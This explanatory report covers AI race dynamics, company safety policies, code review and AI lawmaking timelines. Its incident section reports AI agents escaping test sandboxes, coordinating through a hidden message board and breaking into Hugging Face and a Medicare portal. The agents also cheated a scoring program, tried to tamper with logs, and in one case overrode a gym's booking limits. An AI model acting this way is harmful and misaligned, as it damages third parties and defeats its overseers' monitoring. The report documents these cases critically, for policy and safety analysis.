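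Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *m* sets how much capability matters in the race. When *m* is large, capability mostly decides the outcome, and a team gains little by cutting its precautions.

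Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when developers knew their resources but not how hard it would be to build powerful AI. All teams then face the same decision and choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team reduces its safety level by a small amount *d*.

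- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting another team win, because the AI succeeds with probability *s* in either case and the team values its own success by *e* more. The expected gain is *d* × *s* × *e*/*m*.
- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *d*. The expected cost is *d*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting as long as the gain exceeds the cost. They stop when the two are equal, which gives

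*s* = *m*/(*n* × *e*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With *m* = *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 1/5, and the risk is 80 percent. In the two-team case, each team expects a payoff of 0.25 but would expect 0.5 if both took full precautions. A team that took full precautions alone would usually lose to its less cautious rival.

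### Why knowing more about rivals can increase the risk

In the model, better information intensifies the race. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (*m*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
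| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead must choose one safety level for every case. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in contention. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level by watching the team in second place. That team can overtake only if its safety level is below the leader's by more than the gap in their capabilities, and if the gap is wide, the extra risk of disaster isn't worth it. The leader can therefore keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, which means it takes almost no precautions in a close race. With *m* = *e* = 1, the average lead is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five, which gives the risks of 67 and 83 percent.

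This result concerns information about capability, so it doesn't show that regulators should keep AI companies from learning about each other's safety measures. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it has to make decisions about safety without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Teams in the model can work out how cautious their rivals will be, but a real company may overestimate its rivals' recklessness and weaken its own safeguards unnecessarily. Verified reports on safeguards could prevent that. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement requires.

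### How realistic is the model?

Nobody has measured *m* or *e* for the AI industry, so the percentages are not forecasts. The results are more useful for showing what raises or lowers the risk. The risk always rises when enmity increases or skill matters less. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *m* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk is about 3 percent with two teams and 1 percent with five, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team rarely beats four others.

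The least realistic assumption may be that the race happens once and ends with one winner. AI companies release model after model, and several of them make money at the same time. A company that comes second this spring can lead in the autumn, so it has less reason to risk everything on one release. Customers and governments can also punish a careless company before the next round. But if AI speeds up AI research enough to make an early lead permanent, the single race becomes a better description. The evidence in the previous section doesn't settle whether that will happen.

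Some precautions, such as waiting for a laboratory study, slow development. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that all precautions do, but making a model follow instructions more reliably also improves the product, so a company would do that work without any rule.

The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that each team bears the full loss from a disaster, whereas in Anderson's examples much of the loss falls on others. If five teams don't know any team's capabilities, with *m* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, and each would suffer only half of the loss, a disaster is worth 0.5 to each team instead of 0. A rival's success is also worth 0.5, so the teams consider the two outcomes equally bad, just as they would at an enmity of 1. The risk of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. In this model, making companies liable for the harm they cause has the same effect as reducing the enmity between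 them.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic made a similar argument when it weakened its main safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to cross a capability threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

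PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulatory input, according to Semafor. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic was then under commercial pressure from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and from Chinese developers that sold cheaper models.

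Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act, and politicians had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. One company might also have been unable to build some of the safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of protection against the most capable states stealing a model was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

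In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. They also show that the old commitment was weaker than many people believed. From the start, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second version of the policy extended this to any case in which a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them under certain conditions.

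An appendix to version 3.0 sets out these conditions. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

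These promises cover a race with a clear leader and a race among careful companies. They don't require a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which Armstrong and colleagues find the most dangerous case. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. This matters now because Anthropic has reportedly acknowledged crossing the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the policy also uses to define a highly capable model. The July 2026 version of the policy still includes the appendix on competitors. Anthropic has also clarified that it can pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, as it could before it had a policy.

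OpenAI had introduced a similar clause in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs how it handles severe risks. The clause says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

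The conditions would stop OpenAI from simply copying its least careful competitor, but OpenAI applies them itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject deployment recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Other companies can also see from the clause that OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on their behaviour, so one careless release could weaken safeguards at several companies. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

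These documents show how companies justify their decisions, which may differ from why they make them. A company that simply wanted to move faster would also blame its rivals. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real and argue that Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation than it has.

### Shorter and faster tests

In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*, which relays a TechCrunch article, describes accusations that the company lowered its standards to release models faster and published safety reports late. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the company's updated framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have received additional training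 for a particular purpose. OpenAI did not include this in its list of changes.

OpenAI said that it still used human testers but relied increasingly on automated evaluations, which could keep up with a faster release schedule. A shorter review therefore doesn't have to mean fewer tests, since a computer can run thousands overnight. But automation helps least with dangers nobody has thought to test for, and it can't shorten a trial in which people work in a laboratory for months.

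Anthropic has had trouble with its own schedule. Its original policy required a comprehensive assessment every three months. In 2024 it finished one assessment three days late, then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The longer interval probably improved each assessment but allowed the models to change more between them. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. At the pace METR estimates, its models can change a great deal between reports.

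Companies do not seem to have published comparable testing times for their 2026 models, so it is hard to say whether reviews have become shorter still. In August 2026, however, OpenAI temporarily slowed its testing and tightened security after the Hugging Face breach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

### Incentives to be careful

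Competition can also improve safety. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so since. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls a reasonable cost. These examples suggest that companies will copy a safety measure when outsiders can see it and it costs little. Delaying a release for a long time costs much more, and outsiders may not notice what the delay achieved.

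Reputation matters most to companies that have advertised their caution. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments when it dropped the pause pledge. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but they believe the pledge meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to its reputation. Companies can also lose skilled staff. City AM mentions reports that changes to the policy contributed to the departure of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

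Customers are a less consistent influence. A business that gives an AI agent access to its own files has good reason to pay for one that follows instructions, because the business itself would suffer the damage if the agent didn't. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers from a biological weapon. Some customers want fewer restrictions. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that it could lose Pentagon contracts unless it agreed to revised terms for military use of its model.

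Liability can make companies careful about harm to strangers too, as it did for American banks. It works best when a court can identify who caused a loss and the company can afford to pay for it. A fraudulent withdrawal from a cash machine meets both conditions. A catastrophe could cost more than any company is worth, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking losses greater than its own value.

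Companies have also delayed models despite competition. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, as InfoCom reports. These delays show that companies can sometimes wait. But OpenAI's delay followed a series of security incidents, so it is weak evidence that companies will stop before something goes wrong. Anthropic says its delay was unrelated to any incident.

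Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. Its later proposal, which InfoCom describes, would require companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models exceed a set level of capability. Such standards would let a careful company continue without losing ground to less careful competitors. OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the standards or what role governments would play.

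## What goes wrong when AI software runs before its security is understood?

The vendors that Anderson described sold insecure products and repaired them later. In 2026, several AI models broke into other organisations' computers while developers were still testing the models, so the harm came before any release. Company accounts, government documents and one outside investigation show how long the companies took to notice the break-ins and to tell anyone.

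### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the behaviour back to May, when the company accidentally gave an agent in training a task that required internet access it didn't have. The agent tried to get out and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board. OpenAI shut down the store in early July, but agents built a new board in its replacement and used it in the attack.

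| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym, and those on call advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The store fails under the agents' activity. Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it and shut it down. |
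| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board in the rebuilt store. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI concerns activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
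| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports. |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise its own agents, although its staff had seen related behaviour 46 days before the break-in. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack. People familiar with the investigation said that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

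The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. By 23 July it had stopped all work with the family of models mainly responsible, and it later paused other training.

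Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The technical report partly explains why. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Staff treated the compromised store as a security fault and closed the routes the agents had used, but the agents found new ones within two days.

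The delay also affected the model, because OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed, and the training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Engineers could repair the store in a day or two, but the repair did not remove what the model had learned.

Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while the web version of their report gives a period starting on 26 June. Neither period includes May, when staff first saw the behaviour. According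 to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of the causes could take weeks or months.

Hugging Face and OpenAI had said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but the investigators gave a different account. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs. Hiding the answers better helps much less against agents that study how a company checks their work than against agents that only look for the answers.

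### The Medicare portal

The second case happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became known because of it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files.

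Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training. On 10 September, it emailed the public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

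OpenAI therefore didn't know about the break-in for up to 55 of the 84 days before the email, and for at least 29 days it knew but didn't tell the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks after the email, on 24 September. The delay of at least 29 days is the easiest to avoid. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave a fuller explanation at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to speak to technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon apologised and conceded that the company should have told the government sooner, even with incomplete information.

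The government was slow too. The inbox receives many hoaxes, but Katy Gallagher, one of the ministers responsible, admitted that the agency could manage it better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. More seriously, no Australian agency had detected the intrusion. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

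The damage was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and set up a task force, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime. But an agent that can enter one poorly protected portal may enter another that holds medical records, and an 84-day delay would then be far more serious.

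On 16 September, between the email and Albanese's announcement, OpenAI published a new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting an outside organisation follow a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication makes some sense, because publicity before the victim has repaired a weakness could help other attackers. That risk does not justify delaying a private warning to the victim, who needs it to make the repair.

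OpenAI has since become faster at reporting breaches. Kwon said that it now monitors models in real time during tests, which allowed it to report a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours. It is also reviewing agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data. Few of these cases are public, so the well-known incidents are a poor guide to how common such behaviour is.

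### Misconfiguration, model behaviour and haste

Anthropic and Meta have reported similar breaches. In both cases, the company had given a model internet access by mistake.

| Developer and victim | First made public | What made the breach possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 16 July, by the victim | Unknown flaws in another company's software, and a test that OpenAI resumed after an earlier compromise |
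| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 24 September, by the government | A weakness in the portal, and too little monitoring of the agent |
| Anthropic, three organisations | 30 July, by the developer | Tests with accidental internet access |
| Meta, another company | August, by the developer | A test with accidental internet access |

Braddish, in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*, and Information Age report these two cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's faulty tests dated back to April, so at least three months passed before the company's announcement. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

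A wrong setting explains how a model could reach a stranger's computer, but the model's training and task better explain why it broke in. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI has never seen a model solve. Some of these may be impossible. They make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A company that trains a model never to give up and then gives it a task it can't solve should expect the model to look for a way around the rules.

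Better safeguards could prevent much of this behaviour. In a preliminary experiment after the attack, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software setup from its coding product. Their tendency to break into systems outside the test fell to less than one percent of its previous level. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results come from OpenAI and concern an incident it had already studied, so they may overstate how well the measures would work against new behaviour.

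Agents in ordinary use can overstep too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, describes an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Little was at stake, but the assistant's actions affected the gym and another customer, who had not agreed to take part in a test.

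It is unclear whether competition caused any of this. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it was not a product rushed to market. But OpenAI chose to continue the run in June, and in July it resumed testing two days after discovering the compromise. Those decisions look hasty in hindsight. A company without rivals might have waited longer, for the reasons given in the previous section, but OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor in its report. Staff may instead have underestimated the danger.

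In the Medicare case, Albanese said he assumed OpenAI had commercial reasons for the agent's research into spending on medicines, but OpenAI describes the work as an internal evaluation. Marles called the breach a warning about technology developed "without safeguards and without guardrails", which is a fair description of the agent but doesn't explain why the safeguards were missing. According to the accounts of Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, faulty settings were to blame. Competition may have contributed to all four cases by leaving less time for checks, but nobody has shown that it did.

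### Code that nobody reads

AI also writes much of the code that companies now run, and a flaw in that code can go unnoticed for years. When an engineer submits a change, a colleague usually reviews it before it is merged into the shared code. If AI lets engineers write far more changes, their colleagues will have far more to review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at a medium-sized software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the changes, and the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. Part of that increase may have other causes. The paper also compares each developer's output before and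 after adopting AI, excluding the effects of company-wide changes, and estimates a gain of about 1.5 times. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Code quality seemed to hold up. The share of changes that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reverted an earlier change declined a little. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right because a large rise in code that visibly fails would probably have shown up in these figures.

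Merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence about security. The merge rate can stay high because reviewers have become more lenient. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and code with a security flaw often works perfectly for ordinary users. Nobody has a reason to undo it until a researcher or an attacker finds the flaw, perhaps years later. A rate can also fall while the total grows. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times, but changes per developer rose by 1.8 times, so reverts became a smaller share of changes. Even if AI-written code had the same number of security flaws per line as the old code, each developer would add more than twice as many flaws, because each was changing about 2.2 times as many lines.

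He and colleagues did not count security flaws, and they acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents. A direct test would have examiners search code from people and from AI for exploitable flaws without knowing who wrote it. The earlier research that He and colleagues review mostly concerns how easy code from AI is to maintain, and its conflicting results don't show how easily an attacker could break in. Some studies found greater complexity and more frequent rewriting, while a controlled experiment found no disadvantage for developers who later worked on the code.

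The effect on review is clearer. The number of changes at the company rose 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews rose from 19 to 84 percent.

These percentages understate the shift, because the company now handled 310 changes for every 100 it used to handle. If the review rates apply to those two totals, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. On the same basis, the number of changes on which reviewers commented rose from about 39 to 65, but reviewers couldn't keep up with the total. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month while approving twice as many without comment.

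This company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and wanted engineers to use them, so the shift was probably faster there than elsewhere. Public code shows a similar but less consistent pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that had no traceable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when they weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that it came largely from a few prolific people. The review rate fell below 30 percent for "fleet operators", a name that suggests people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

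Other studies of open-source projects disagree about how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review, and that changes from people with little responsibility for the code went through especially quickly. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although all five agents' changes were merged faster. A study by He and colleagues also found slightly more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones by the same author. Reviewers don't seem to be less careful with code because AI wrote it. The problem is the volume of code, which leaves them less time to review any change.

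Automated review can help if it catches flaws that people miss. Suppose a person and an AI reviewer each find half of the flaws in a change. Only a quarter of the flaws get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but half get through if they overlook the same ones, so the second review adds nothing. An AI reviewer similar to the model that wrote the code might well share its blind spots. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate these tools, and recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

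AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's daily output of code has grown eightfold. Unless its staff also spend eight times as many hours on review, each line gets less human attention than it used to, including in the software that monitors and contains the company's own models.

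## How long does it take to make and enforce an AI law?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and the European Union would gain the power to fine them three weeks later. California officials later said that the attack fell outside their law. Lawmakers had spent years on both laws, whose history shows which steps take the most time and how much work remains after a legislature votes.

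### From proposal to enforcement

The table compares three Western laws with China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Each name in brackets is a leading AI model from that month. Several companies often had models of similar ability, so the choice is approximate.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First duties | First enforcement power | Months from proposal to enforcement |
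|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 (GPT-3) | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | August 2025 (GPT-5) | August 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 63 |
| California's SB 53, from its own introduction | January 2025 (o1) | September 2025 (GPT-5) | January 2026 (Claude Opus 4.5) | January 2026 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 12 |
| The same law, from the vetoed SB 1047 | February 2024 (GPT-4) | September 2025 (GPT-5) | January 2026 (Claude Opus 4.5) | January 2026 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 23 |
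| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 (o1) | December 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 |
| China's Interim Measures | April 2023 (GPT-4) | July 2023 (GPT-4) | August 2023 (GPT-4) | August 2023 (GPT-4) | 4 |

The EU took 39 months to bring its AI Act into force, in August 2024, and it was another 24 months before anyone could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that these rules had applied for a year by then, but the European Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines during that year.

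California was much faster, partly because the legislature did not have to decide what counts as a safe model. SB 53 instead requires companies to write and publish their own safety frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that this kind of transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

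Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which is too new to have a track record. Its annual independent audits begin in 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

China's four months are not directly comparable, because government agencies issued the measures without a vote in a legislature. Agencies elsewhere can also move faster than parliaments when a statute already gives them the power. China's example shows that writing rules for AI need not take years, but it is little evidence about whether a democracy could pass a new statute that quickly.

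### What 39 months could mean

These periods matter more when development speeds up. Suppose a legislature takes 39 months, as the EU did, while AI improves 1.9 times as fast as it used to, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic. The law then has to deal with as much progress as AI used to make in 74 months (39 × 1.9), or more than six years.

The gap could be larger if AI progress speeds up further progress. In the feedback model described earlier, each doubling of software takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Suppose the first takes 12 months.

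- At a steady rate, 39 months hold 39/12 = 3.3 doublings, which is roughly a tenfold improvement.
- If each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, the first three take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months. The fourth is almost complete after 39 months, which makes 3.9 doublings, or a 15-fold improvement.
- If the fraction is 0.71, the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Eight fit into about 38 months and a ninth has begun, which makes 8.8 doublings, or a 430-fold improvement.

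The same method gives much smaller differences for shorter periods.

| Time to make the law | Former progress at 1.9 times the old rate | Doublings at a steady rate | Doublings at 0.87 | Doublings at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (SB 53) | 23 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 23 months (SB 53, from SB 1047) | 44 months | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 39 months (EU AI Act) | 74 months | 3.3 | 3.9 | 8.8 |

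This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how long the first doubling would take. The 8.8 figure is especially unreliable, since at that fraction the formula reaches infinitely many doublings after 41 months. But the comparison between rows holds more generally. Quick lawmaking becomes more valuable if progress accelerates, since cutting a legislature's work from 39 months to 23 avoids little more than one doubling at a steady rate but more than six in the fastest case.

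### Drafting and negotiation

The April 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. It had no chapter on models that can do almost any task with text. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and the European Parliament and national governments then had to add rules for such models while negotiating the rest of the Act. They reached agreement in December 2023. The delay had one benefit, since a law passed in 2022 would probably have needed an early amendment to cover the models that now cause the most concern.

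A veto delayed AI regulation in California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it. The bill would have required large developers to have yearly outside audits and to keep the ability to shut down their models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

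Newsom then asked a group of experts for a framework, which lawmakers used to write SB 53 (The San Francisco Standard, *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI*, 2025). The group published its report in June 2025, more than halfway through the legislative year. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Mehta Stein and Harris (2025) complained that this left no time for a law on who pays when AI causes harm, and compared the move to tobacco companies' delaying tactics. The comparison seems too harsh, because Newsom signed SB 53 only three months after the report. But they were right about liability, which SB 53 leaves out.

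A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up California's AI policy by about two years. The delay looks shorter in the table, where counting from SB 1047 adds only 11 months to the time SB 53 took. But SB 53 dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, and more than two years after the veto California still has neither, so for those measures two years is if anything an underestimate. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who signed the letter, say they don't regret it, and Khanna argues that the federal government should regulate instead.

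Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet made the same argument, lobbying against SB 53 because they preferred uniform national rules. Anthropic supported the bill but agreed that federal standards were needed. A single national law would be easier to follow than fifty state laws, but Congress has not passed one, so a state that waited for Congress would have no rules.

States also wait for each other. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor, Kathy Hochul, can ask for changes to a bill that has already passed. In October she still had not signed it, and MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, expected California's new law to give her political cover to sign, which she did in December.

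### Standards and transition periods

When a law requires companies to make a system "accurate" or "robust", someone has to define what that means in practice. In the EU, technical standards provide much of that definition. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty. If there is no standard, the company has to interpret the law itself and may get it wrong.

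The Act's strictest duties for AI systems, as opposed to models, apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. Companies originally had to comply by August 2026, or by August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European standards bodies were due to finish the standards for these duties in April 2025 but missed that deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postpones the duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028.

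The omnibus delays the two sets of high-risk rules by 16 and 12 months, so they will start 79 and 87 months after the Commission proposed the Act. Companies complained, fairly, that nobody had told them in enough detail how to comply. That problem did not come from any change in AI, but the delay means that people whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job will wait longer for protection.

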